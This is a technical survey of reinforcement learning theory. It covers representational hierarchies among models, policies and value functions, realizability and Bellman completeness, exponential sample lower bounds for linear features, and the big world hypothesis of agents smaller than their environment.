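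A policy for this task only has to pick a gate that is ready for evaluation, and Feng and Zhong show that an AC⁰ circuit can do so. But the value of the initial state depends on the final output of the circuit being evaluated, and computing that output is P-complete. The policy is easier to represent because each action does only a small part of the computation and the environment stores the result for the next step, whereas the value function has to compute the final output before any gate has been evaluated.

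| Environment | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | In TC⁰ but not AC⁰ |
| Circuit value | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | P-complete |
| 3-SAT | AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Feng and Zhong read their results as a potential hierarchy in which the model is easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. The ordering of the policy and the value function holds quite generally. If the number of actions is not too large, a circuit for the optimal Q-function needs only some added comparisons to produce an optimal policy, so the Q-function can't be much simpler than the policy.

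The other half, that the model is simplest, has easy counterexamples. If no action ever brings a reward, the values are zero everywhere and any policy is optimal, however complicated the transitions are. Feng and Zhong consider such cases untypical, but this seems too dismissive because milder versions are common. If a robot sorts parcels beside a busy road and its camera also records the traffic, a complete model would have to predict the traffic even though it doesn't affect the parcels. The hierarchy is more plausible for models that leave out whatever doesn't affect the reward.

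### The first results, and a warning about encodings

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gave the first separation of this kind for neural networks. In its example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. One action doubles the number and drops the whole-number part, which in binary removes the first digit after the point and shifts the others left. The other action does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The reward is 1 if the number is at least one half (its first binary digit is 1) and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for taking the second action.

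Each action's transition function has at most three straight pieces. The best policy uses the second action when digit $H+1$ is 0. This turns the digit into a 1, which brings a reward when it reaches the front. For $H=3$ and the state 0.1010, the fourth digit is 0. The second action shifts the number to 0.010 and adds 0.001, giving 0.011.

This policy changes its action at every state that is a multiple of $2^{-(H+1)}$, so it has 16 pieces for $H=3$ and about two million for $H=20$. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces exponential in $H$ to earn even 92% of the best possible return. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy.

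The same policy is trivial if the input arrives as binary digits, because the agent only has to read one of them. So the result depends on both the task and the encoding of its states. The circuit results also depend on the encoding, since they assume that states arrive as bits in a given order.

To test whether such cases are rare, Dong and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 environments on the same number line, with at most four pieces in each transition function and a horizon of 10. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the transitions fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

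They then trained DQN on one environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose optimal Q-function has about 40,000. It failed to reach a near-optimal return even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. They take this as a sign of a fundamental limit on approximation, but the result could also be explained by training not finding an optimal policy that the network could represent. A single hidden layer of that size can produce up to 16,385 pieces, which is too few for the exact Q-function but far more than necessary for some function whose greedy policy is optimal.

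*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proves a result that is stronger than any of these in one respect, because it applies to circuits with any number of layers. The paper constructs environments in which each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one. It shows that no circuit of polynomial size can represent, for all of these environments, a policy that earns even a modest fraction of the best return. The proof assumes that circuits of this size cannot solve every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is widely believed.

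### Measurements on simulated robots

All of these environments were designed to be difficult or picked at random, so Zhu and colleagues also looked at five standard MuJoCo tasks: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. They trained an agent on each with soft actor-critic, a common actor-critic method, and recorded the states and actions it went through. Then they fitted separate small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the transitions, the rewards and the agent's Q-function. For each they computed the relative error

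$$e=\frac{\text{average squared error of the fit}}{\text{average squared size of the target}}$$

so that quantities on different scales could be compared. They ran each experiment five times. In all five tasks the error for the Q-function was much greater than the errors for transitions and rewards. The order stayed the same with other network sizes, from one hidden layer of 16 units to three of 64, and when they estimated the Q-values by averaging the returns of three simulated runs.

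Feng and Zhong did a similar experiment on four tasks, including Humanoid, and also measured the policy's error. They used a different training method, TD3, and data sets of 30,000 to 300,000 samples. The value function again had the largest error, followed by the policy. Transitions and rewards both had smaller errors.

The agreement is encouraging for the hierarchy, but the experiments support less than the theorems suggest. The definition of $e$ refers to the best network of a given size, but the researchers could measure only trained networks, so their measurements include optimisation error. Transitions are also easier to approximate because a robot's next state is a fraction of a second away and resembles the current one, so a network that mostly copies its input already does well. In the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the target was the output of the agent's own Q-network,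 which a network of the same size can represent perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a Q-function needs more capacity than a small network has, a problem that a designer can solve by adding units.

Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic task whose Q-function a large network could not represent, but did not find one. The tasks they tried included a humanoid given different goals, a robot hand turning a cube and a set of robot-arm tasks. With enough samples, ordinary soft actor-critic matched the best known performance on all of them.

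Some methods for training language models use a critic, a second network that estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out correct. In a more recent test, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed model's success rate on mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones. They interpret this as the limit that Feng and Zhong's theory predicts, since a transformer that outputs its estimate in one pass stays within TC⁰ however many parameters it has. Critics that reasoned in writing before giving an estimate improved more reliably with size, although they had also been trained on reasoning written by GPT-5.

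The theory explains the flat curve, but it isn't the only explanation. The critics' accuracy also varied sharply with the random seed. A limit on what a network can represent is the same for every seed, so that variation must come from training.

### Where the missing computation can come from

The negative results mostly concern circuits or networks with a fixed number of layers, and letting the number of layers grow helps more in some environments than in others. Parity becomes easy, even with only AND, OR and NOT gates, because a circuit can compare bits in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds for 40 bits. Computing the values in the circuit-value environment requires a network with about as many layers as the longest chain of gates, or a recurrent network that applies the same layers repeatedly. Extra depth is probably not enough for 3-SAT, because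 most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-size circuits solve it.

A deep network can represent a value function compactly and still be hard to train. The Q-function on the number line has a compact form with $H$ layers, each of which carries out one step of the Bellman equation. Dong and colleagues tried a network of this type and found it hard to optimise even in their toy environment.

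Planning at decision time is another source of computation. An agent can use a model to try every sequence of $k$ actions and apply its Q-function only to the states where they end. Dong and colleagues proved that, in their number-line environment, each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces the Q-function needs. In the random environment where DQN had failed, planning three steps ahead with a learned model was enough for a near-optimal return. Planning four steps ahead also improved results on the simulated humanoid, but made little difference on simpler robots.

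A model can be easy to represent but hard to plan with, so ease of representation alone is not a sufficient reason for an agent to learn one. With two actions, looking $k$ steps ahead by brute force means trying $2^k$ sequences. An agent in the 3-SAT environment can have a perfect model and still face an NP-complete problem before its first move. Feng and Zhong acknowledge this and count planning error as optimisation error. Under this accounting, the hierarchy shows whether the difficulty is in the stored function or in the search at decision time, but it doesn't measure the total difficulty.

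The distinction still matters for learning. Guarantees about how many samples an agent needs usually assume realizability, which means that the class of functions the agent can represent contains the one it seeks. Learning with a larger class generally takes more samples. If the model is the simplest of the three functions, a learner can satisfy the assumption with a smaller class.

### Measuring the capacity that a task demands

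A measure of the capacity a task demands would have to specify what the agent represents, how the states are encoded and what fraction of the best return is good enough. It would have to consider every policy that reaches that return, since a task may have a complicated optimal policy and a simple one that earns 99% as much. It should distinguish width from depth, because a neural network can handle the parity environment with more units per layer, whereas computing the values in the circuit-value environment appears to need more sequential steps. To be useful in practice, the measure should be computable before anyone has solved the task.

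No existing measure does all this. Complexity classes describe how the computation required grows with the size of the input, so they apply to families of environments and can't be used to rank two robots with a fixed number of joints. The number of straight pieces applies to a single function, but Dong and colleagues doubt that it reflects what makes a real task hard for a network, and suggest looking at the size of the weights. The error of a small trained network is easy to measure but depends on how the network is trained.

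Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, proposes measuring a policy's complexity by the boundaries at which its action changes. A shop that reorders whenever its stock falls below 20 items has one such boundary, whether its warehouse holds a hundred items or a million. This separates the complexity of the policy from that of the value function and from the number of states. But the theory covers only problems whose optimal policies have this kind of regular structure, and it assumes an optimal policy is already known.

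Researchers can set an upper limit on the capacity a particular task requires by finding a small network that does well. The linear policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues provide limits of this kind. When a small network fails, there is usually no proof that a larger one was necessary, and the training may equally be the cause.

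## Why a solution that can be represented may still be impossible to learn

When a supervised learner can represent the function it needs, a moderate number of examples is usually enough to find it or a close approximation. Since 2019, however, theorists have proved that a reinforcement learning agent with a suitable representation can still need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon.

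### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Realizability has three versions. A class of environment models is realizable if it contains the true transition probabilities and rewards, a class of Q-functions if it contains $Q^*$, and a class of policies if it contains an optimal policy. The policy version assumes the least, because the true model yields $Q^*$ and $Q^*$ yields an optimal policy. Theorists call a problem agnostic when they assume none of the three and ask only that the learner match the best policy in its class.

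Realizability of $Q^*$ concerns a single function, but fitted Q-iteration handles many others on the way. It computes its targets for step $h$ from whatever imperfect estimate $f$ it has for step $h+1$. Write $\mathcal{T}_h$ for this one-step value update:

$$(\mathcal{T}_h f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big]$$

A class is Bellman complete if, for every step $h$ and every candidate $f$ for step $h+1$, the updated function $\mathcal{T}_h f$ is a candidate for step $h$. Completeness implies realizability, because applying the update repeatedly, starting from zero after the last step, produces $Q^*$.

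A class can contain $Q^*$ without being complete, as a task with two steps shows. At step 1 there is one state with one action, which leads without reward to a second state. There the agent can go left for a reward of 1 or right for no reward. Suppose the learner has one candidate function for each step, and both are correct. The step 2 function gives left a value of 1 and right a value of 0, and the step 1 function gives the only action a value of 1. This class is complete. If we add a second candidate for step 2 that gives left a value of 0.4 and right a value of 0.7, the class still contains $Q^*$ but is no longer complete, because updating from the new candidate gives a value of 0.7 at step 1, where the only candidate gives 1.

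Adding the value 0.7 to the candidates for step 1 would fix the problem here. In a longer task, the candidates for the step before would then have to include the update of that new value, and so on back to the start. When a supervised learner underfits, switching to a richer class will not raise its approximation error. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) warns that a richer class can make a violation of completeness worse.

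### Accurate estimates and poor policies

Functions other than $Q^*$ matter because estimates contain errors, and the agent acts on its estimates. How much an error costs depends on where the agent goes. To see this, let $\pi$ be the policy that acts greedily on an estimate $f$, and compare it with an optimal policy from the starting state $s_1$. Adding and subtracting $Q_1^*(s_1,\pi(s_1))$, the return from taking $\pi$'s action once and acting optimally afterwards, gives

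$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^\pi(s_1)=\big[V_1^*(s_1)-Q_1^*(s_1,\pi(s_1))\big]+\big[Q_1^*(s_1,\pi(s_1))-V_1^\pi(s_1)\big]$$

The left bracket is the cost of $\pi$'s first action. In the right bracket, both terms begin with the same action, so they have the same immediate reward and the same distribution of next states. What remains is the average of $V_2^*(s_2)-V_2^\pi(s_2)$ over the states to which $\pi$ leads. This is the original difference one step later, so the same split applies again. After $H$ splits,

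$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[V_h^*(s)-Q_h^*(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

This is a form of the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. The average is over $d_h^\pi$, the states that the new policy visits.

The policy $\pi$ chose its action because $f$ rated it at least as highly as the optimal one. Its loss in any state is therefore at most the sum of $f$'s errors on those two actions. Training, however, makes the errors small on average over the training distribution $\mu_h$, not over $d_h^\pi$. The concentrability coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio $d_h^{\pi'}(s,a)/\mu_h(s,a)$ for any policy $\pi'$, step, state and action. If the average absolute error on the training data is at most $\epsilon$ at every step, then

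$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le 2HC\epsilon$$

Suppose an agent at a fork can turn left into a room where it earns 0.6, or right into a room where it earns nothing. Only one training episode in a thousand turned right. The value estimate is correct except in the right-hand room, where it is 1 instead of 0, and at the right turn, where bootstrapping has copied the same error. The average error on the training data is only 0.001 at each step, but the greedy policy turns right every time and earns 0 instead of 0.6. In this example, $C$ is 1,000.

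This distribution mismatch is systematic, because a greedy policy tends to visit states whose values are overestimated. In supervised learning, by contrast, predictions don't change which inputs arrive next, so average error on the training distribution remains a fair guide to error in use.

### Errors that grow with every step

Much of the theory uses linear functions, for which exact results are possible. The agent receives $d$ numbers, called features, for each state and action, and estimates the Q-function as a weighted sum of them, $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$. The features might come from the last hidden layer of a trained network.

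With unlimited data covering all the features, realizability would be enough for fitted Q-iteration. It would fit the last step exactly, so the targets for the previous step would also be exact, and so on back to the first step. With finite data, each fit is slightly wrong. *RL with Linear Features*, a set of lecture slides by Brantley and Kakade, compares what happens to the error with and without completeness.

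If the class is complete, the updated estimate is itself linear, so regression can match it. The largest error at step $h$ is no more than the largest error at step $h+1$ plus a little new noise, so the errors only add up. If the class is only realizable, the updated estimate may not be linear, and regression replaces it with the nearest linear function. This limits the average squared error, but the next update takes a maximum over actions and can depend on the estimate at any point. Even with the best choice of training points, the largest value of a linear function can be $\sqrt d$ times its root-mean-square value. The guarantee therefore worsens by a factor of $\sqrt d$ per step. With $d = 16$ features and 10 steps, the total factor is $4^{10}$, about a million.

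Brantley and Kakade also describe an environment in which such growth occurs. Each step has $m$ ordinary states and one hub. The agent must estimate the value of the starting hub from a fixed log that contains transitions only from ordinary states. Under the features used, the hub's value must equal $\sqrt m$ times the average, over the ordinary states, of the value of the action that leads to the next hub. Every policy has an exactly linear Q-function, and the log covers all $d=2m$ feature directions equally.

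The rewards at the last step are +1 or −1, and their average is either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. Going back one step multiplies the hub's value by $\sqrt m$, so the value at the start is either 0 or 1. With 20 features and 10 steps, the learner has to distinguish an average reward of 0 from an average of 0.00001, which takes about ten billion samples. An agent that could act in the environment would not have this problem, because it could visit all 110 states.

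The log covers the features perfectly but never contains a hub, so its concentrability is infinite. Covering the states as well would not make realizability sufficient for learning. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Dylan Foster and colleagues that learning from a fixed data set can be intractable even when concentrability is good and the value-function class is realizable.

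### The exponential lower bounds

For ordinary linear regression with $d$ features, the average squared error of the fit is about $\sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of examples. With 1,000 features and a noise variance of 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100,000 examples, however many possible inputs there are.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that nothing similar holds for an agent whose features are good but slightly inexact. It left open the case of an exactly linear $Q^*$. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) gave a negative answer for that case too. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality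 Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) then added the assumption that the best action in every state is better than the others by at least a fixed amount. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $c$ is a positive constant, and the sample counts omit constant factors.

| Result | What is linear in the features | Access to the environment | Required closeness to the best return | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
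| Du and colleagues | Q-functions of all policies, to within $\delta$ | Any state, with known transitions | 0.5 | $\min\{S,\,2^H,\,e^{d\delta^2/16}\}$ |
| Du and colleagues | An optimal policy, exactly and with a margin | Any state, with known transitions | 0.25 | $\min\{2^H,\,2^d\}$ |
| Weisz and colleagues | $Q^*$, exactly | Simulator for any state and action | A small constant | $\min\{e^{cd},\,2^H\}$ |
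| Wang and colleagues | $Q^*$, exactly, with a clear best action | Episodes from the start only | 0.05 | $2^{c\min\{d,H\}}$ |

For approximately linear Q-functions, with an error of $\delta=0.1$, 100,000 features and 50 steps, the bound is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, episodes if there are at least that many states. This holds even with two actions and no randomness in the environment. It also holds when the agent already knows where its actions lead, so the difficulty is not exploration in the usual sense. However, Du and colleagues point out that an agent that can watch an optimal linear policy needs only polynomially many samples to imitate it.

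The three bounds for Q-functions rely on the fact that a $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If each possible location of the reward gets one of these directions as its features, a weight vector pointing in that direction gives a high value at that location and almost zero at the others. The Q-function is then close to linear regardless of where the reward is, so the features can't be used to locate it. The bound for linear policies uses a different large set of vectors, in which a flat boundary can separate any one vector from all the rest with a margin. A linear policy can therefore choose one action in any single state and a different action in all the others.

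Making $Q^*$ exactly linear takes more care. Wang and colleagues use an environment with states numbered 1 to $m$, actions numbered the same way, and an end state. Each number $i$ has a unit vector $v_i$, and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −1/6 and 1/6. With $d$ dimensions, $m$ can be about $e^{d/288}$. One secret action, with vector $v_*$, is best in every state. Apart from a special rule for an action with the same number as its state, the environment works as follows:

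- The secret action ends the episode with a reward of $\langle v_i,v_*\rangle+\tfrac13$.
- Any other action $j$ costs $p/3$, where $p=\langle v_i,v_j\rangle+\tfrac13$. It moves the agent to state $j$ with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the episode with no further reward.

An agent that takes action $j$ and then acts optimally can expect

$$-\frac p3+p\Big(\langle v_j,v_*\rangle+\frac13\Big)=p\,\langle v_j,v_*\rangle$$

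The thirds cancel, and the result is linear in the known features $p\,v_j$, with the unknown weights $v_*$. Unless the agent tries the secret action, the rewards and transition probabilities before the last step are the same whichever action is secret. The agent can therefore learn about the secret action only by happening to try it or by reaching the last step, where the rewards depend on $v_*$. But $p$ is never more than one half, so few episodes get that far. With 5,000 features and 25 steps, there are about 35 million actions, and the probability that an episode reaches the last step is at most one in 17 million.

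The same environment is easy with a simulator, because the agent can start at the last step, request 5,000 well-chosen rewards and solve for $v_*$. Access to arbitrary states can therefore make an exponential difference, although it makes almost none for agents that use tables.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, partly removed the need for a huge number of actions. They proved an exponential lower bound on queries that needs only about $\min\{d^{1/4},H^{1/2}\}$ actions, though the exponent shrinks to the same size. If the number of actions is fixed and transitions are deterministic, polynomially many queries are enough. They also found that the problem is tractable when both $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are linear in the features in every state, but can take exponentially many queries when they are linear only in the states the agent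 can reach, even if the planner knows the features of all states in advance.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

A linear environment is one whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features: $R(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\beta\rangle$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\psi(s')\rangle$. Updating any function $f$ then gives

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a)=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\;\beta+\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Big\rangle$$

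which is linear whatever $f$ was, so completeness comes for free. Long and Han report that many algorithms learn such environments with a number of samples polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the desired accuracy. The price is a strong assumption about the features, which must predict the probability of every possible next state.

Completeness can also hold without a linear environment, and a fixed data set is then enough if it covers the features well. Brantley and Kakade give the number of samples as roughly $\kappa H^6d^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ compares the coverage of the data with the best possible and equals 1 when they match. Doubling the horizon $H$ multiplies this number by 64, whereas it squares the number of samples needed in the environment with the hubs. However, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that realizability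 and completeness together are not enough when the data cover only part of what policies can reach.

An agent that collects its own data can learn sample-efficiently if completeness holds and the coverability coefficient is low, even if it doesn't know which distribution covers all policies well. These guarantees limit the number of samples needed, not the computing time. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that the standard exploration bonuses are not linear in the features, so adding a bonus to the estimated values undoes the benefit of completeness.

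Resets can replace completeness. Ideally, an agent would pick the function with the smallest Bellman error, the gap between $f(s,a)$ and its updated value. But a single transition isn't enough to separate this gap from random variation in the outcome. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1 with equal probability. The correct value, 0.5, differs from each outcome by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25 even though its Bellman error is zero. If the agent can return to the same state and sample a second, independent outcome, it can multiply the two differences instead of squaring one. The product is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 otherwise, so it averages to zero, matching the Bellman error. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* reports that resets to states already seen, together with coverability and a realizable class of Q-functions, are enough for learning with polynomially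 many samples.

Another assumption is that every policy has an exactly linear Q-function, not just the optimal policy. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) showed that an agent can then learn from ordinary episodes with polynomially many samples, although the algorithm is computationally inefficient. Such an environment differs from a linear MDP only in having states where all actions are worth about the same, and the algorithm learns to skip these states. With a fixed log, the form of the data matters. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) gets a polynomial guarantee under the same assumption if the log consists of complete episodes and has good concentrability. The log in the hub example has neither property.

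### Is completeness necessary?

Gene Li's post sets out two open problems. For Q-functions, the question is whether an agent that can only play episodes from the start can learn with a number of samples polynomial in

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}},\quad \log|\mathcal{Q}|,\quad A,\quad H,\quad 1/\epsilon$$

when its class $\mathcal{Q}$ is realizable but not complete. Here $A$ is the number of actions. Zakaria Mhammedi, Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin posed the problem formally in 2024 and conjectured that the answer is no.

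A proof of that conjecture would need an unusual family of environments. When a class of models is realizable, learning is possible with a number of samples that depends on the logarithm of the number of models. A hard family must therefore contain roughly $2^{2^H}$ environments that share only about $2^H$ optimal Q-functions. It must also become easy to learn once resets are available. Li knows of no construction with those properties.

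The other problem is that a policy class may not be policy complete. A class is policy complete if, for every policy in the class and every step, it also contains the rule that picks the best action assuming the agent follows that policy afterwards. Policy search by dynamic programming relies on this property. It trains the rule for the last step first, then works backwards, holding the later rules fixed. If those later rules are imperfect, the best rule for the current step may lie outside the class, even if the class contains an optimal policy.

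Coverability alone can't help a learner that has only a policy class, so the problem also assumes that the learner can start episodes from a reset distribution with good concentrability. The question is whether realizability then suffices for learning with polynomially many samples, and Li suspects that it does not. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proved that no algorithm can succeed in the agnostic version. With realizability, it proved only that particular algorithms fail, including policy search by dynamic programming, and a trivial method solves its counterexample.

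Research from 2026 does not appear to have removed the need for completeness in the Q-function problem. For example, *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (May 2026) still assumes both completeness and coverability.

### Do worst-case bounds matter in practice?

The lower bounds show that every algorithm fails in some environment, but that environment may be one nobody needs to solve, such as the one with 35 million actions. Common benchmarks also lack some of its difficulties. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) notes that the classic control tasks, the MuJoCo robots and Atari games without artificially repeated actions all have deterministic transitions, and that their randomness comes mainly from the starting state. If the rewards are also deterministic and $Q^*$ is exactly linear, a result by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy guarantees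 that an agent will act suboptimally in at most $d$ episodes, because each such episode rules out one more direction for the unknown weights.

That guarantee depends on exact linearity, which no trained network provides. The bound for approximate features holds in deterministic environments, and Du and colleagues argue that it is not pathological, because almost any random choice of features makes their construction hard. But they vary only the features and keep the same environment, a tree with a single hidden reward, so their argument is little evidence of how often real tasks resemble that tree.

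The positive theory also fits poorly with practice. If algorithms depended on completeness, adding units to a network could break them, yet engineers routinely enlarge networks. Li doubts that completeness holds in practice even approximately, and cites experiments from 2021 as evidence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that completeness can rarely be verified in advance.

The lower bounds show that a network's being large enough to represent the answer can't fully explain why it learned a task. When DQN masters an Atari game, part of the explanation must be a feature of the game or the data, such as predictable transitions, frequent rewards, or training episodes that pass through the states a good player would visit. The bounds don't predict that a particular robot will fail to learn.

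## Agents smaller than their world, and networks that stop learning

Most guarantees in the theory assume realizability. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued that for many problems this assumption will never hold. Their big world hypothesis supports an argument with three steps:

1. The world is far larger than any agent inside it.
2. The agent therefore can't represent the optimal value function or policy, however much data it gets.
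3. A good agent must therefore keep adapting, and use its limited capacity for whatever matters at the moment.

The idea was already in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which aims at long-lived agents in a world vastly more complex than they are. According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed, published by the Canadian research institute Amii (2023), methods that work well for over-parameterised networks can fail in a big world, and algorithms that learn continually with little computation are more promising.

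### Does a large world put the optimum out of reach?

The world is clearly larger than any physical agent, because it contains the agent's computer and every other computer. But the optimal policy in a large world can still be simple. For example, a shop can follow the rule of reordering whenever its stock falls below 20 items, and that rule stays just as short however complex the surrounding economy is. The optimum is out of reach only if the reward also depends on a great deal of the world's detail.

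That is more plausible for an agent with many goals. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model, so a limit on the model's accuracy also limits the agent's performance.

An obvious reply is that designers can add capacity until the gap no longer matters. Whether this works depends on how fast the error falls. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define an agent's capacity $c$ as the amount of information about its past that it can hold, and $\mathcal{L}(c)$ as the lowest long-run prediction error possible with that capacity. They call an environment $k$-complex if

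$$\mathcal{L}(c)=\Theta\left(\frac{1}{c^k}\right)$$

which means that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/c^k$. If $k=1$, doubling the capacity halves the error. If $k=0.1$, halving the error takes 1,024 times the capacity. The gap never closes completely in either case, but with $k=1$ a designer can make it small at a reasonable price. The hypothesis doesn't supply the exponent, so it can't rule out the reply in general.

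Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on Rule 110, a row of black and white cells whose simple update rule can carry out any computation if the row is infinitely long. They simulated 32 cells, showed a network 16 of them, and trained it to predict those same cells up to 16 steps ahead. For predictions further ahead, doubling the network's size roughly halved the error. This shows that a small test can imitate some features of a big world, but it doesn't provide evidence about the exponent for a real one.

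The reply also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent grows. If a trading program doubles its capacity and its competitors do the same, the market it has to predict becomes more complicated too.

### Does a limited agent have to keep learning?

Even an agent that can't represent the optimum may do best by settling on one approximate solution. In the earlier example of a straight-line learner that has to match $x^2$, the best fixed slope leaves an average squared error of 0.0125. The learner could instead reset its slope after every example to fit that example exactly, which researchers call tracking. If the inputs drift back and forth in steps of 0.01, tracking keeps the squared error from ever exceeding 0.0001. But if they arrive in random order, tracking produces an average squared error of 0.061, nearly five times that of the fixed slope.

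Limited capacity therefore favours continual learning only when recent experience is a better guide to the near future than older experience. Kumar and colleagues accept that if the whole history is equally informative, an agent whose memory is full may as well ignore new data. But they argue that the real world isn't like that, which seems right for most places where a long-lived agent would work.

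Such an agent may have other reasons to adapt. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) points out that computing may become cheaper during the agent's lifetime, which would make a fixed way of using it wasteful. Today's agents rarely face this issue because designers usually stop the learning before deployment.

### An agent simulated inside its environment

Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent and its environment as separate, and allows the agent to be the larger of the two. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on the agent from the fact that it is inside the environment.

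The environment is an infinite collection of cells that all follow the same local rule, which can carry out any computation. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold an internal state, which plays the role of a network's parameters. If the input cells contain everything outside the agent that can affect its next internal state, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partly observed world.

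An agent with ten internal black-or-white cells has 1,024 possible internal states. If its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so it can never produce a pattern with a period longer than 1,024 steps. A larger agent has a higher limit, but some patterns will always exceed it.

This limit doesn't determine what the agent should do, so Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that prints $x$ when given $y$. The agent's behaviour $b$ is the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity at time $t$ over the next $T$ steps is

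$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Suppose an agent sees only its own outputs. If it outputs only zeros, its interactivity is close to zero, because a very short program can print its future. If its outputs are coin flips, its interactivity is also close to zero, because the past does not help predict them. If it keeps repeating a random pattern of 1,000 bits, its interactivity over 1,000 steps is about 1,000, because its future takes a long program to describe from scratch but is easy to copy from the past.

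One of the paper's two main theorems bounds the highest possible interactivity between $\alpha C-O(1)$ and $C+O(1)$, where $C$ is the agent's capacity and $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1. The proof of the lower bound describes an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search through possible futures. The proof of the upper bound appears to have a gap. It treats the agent as the source of all its behaviour, but the definition of behaviour includes inputs. If the environment keeps repeating the same random million-bit pattern, even a tiny agent that ignores it has an interactivity of about a million. The upper bound holds when the agent's only inputs are its own outputs.

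The other theorem concerns a practical version of the objective, because no algorithm can compute $K$ in general. It replaces program length with the squared error $\delta^2$ of a predictor that forecasts the agent's behaviour:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1})-\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})\Big)$$

The error on the left comes from a predictor frozen at its current parameters, and the error on the right from a copy that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this difference is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Much of this follows from the definition, because a predictor that stops learning makes the two errors equal and the sum zero. The theorem shows that there is a goal for which an agent of any size must keep learning, but not that walking or trading is such a goal, and they describe the link between interactivity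 and adaptability as speculative. In the part of the proof about the agent made of cells, "stops learning" means that the agent's internal state never changes again, so a network with frozen weights and a working memory would still count as learning.

In the accompanying experiment, the agent has no outside world and sees only its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor forecasts its future actions. At every step the agent simulates ten actions ahead and adjusts its policy to widen the gap between the frozen predictor's error and the learning predictor's error. Policies with rectified linear units failed to sustain interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear policies, which have several layers but no nonlinear units between them, produced a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear function could predict only briefly. Widening these networks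 raised interactivity slightly, and deepening them raised it a lot.

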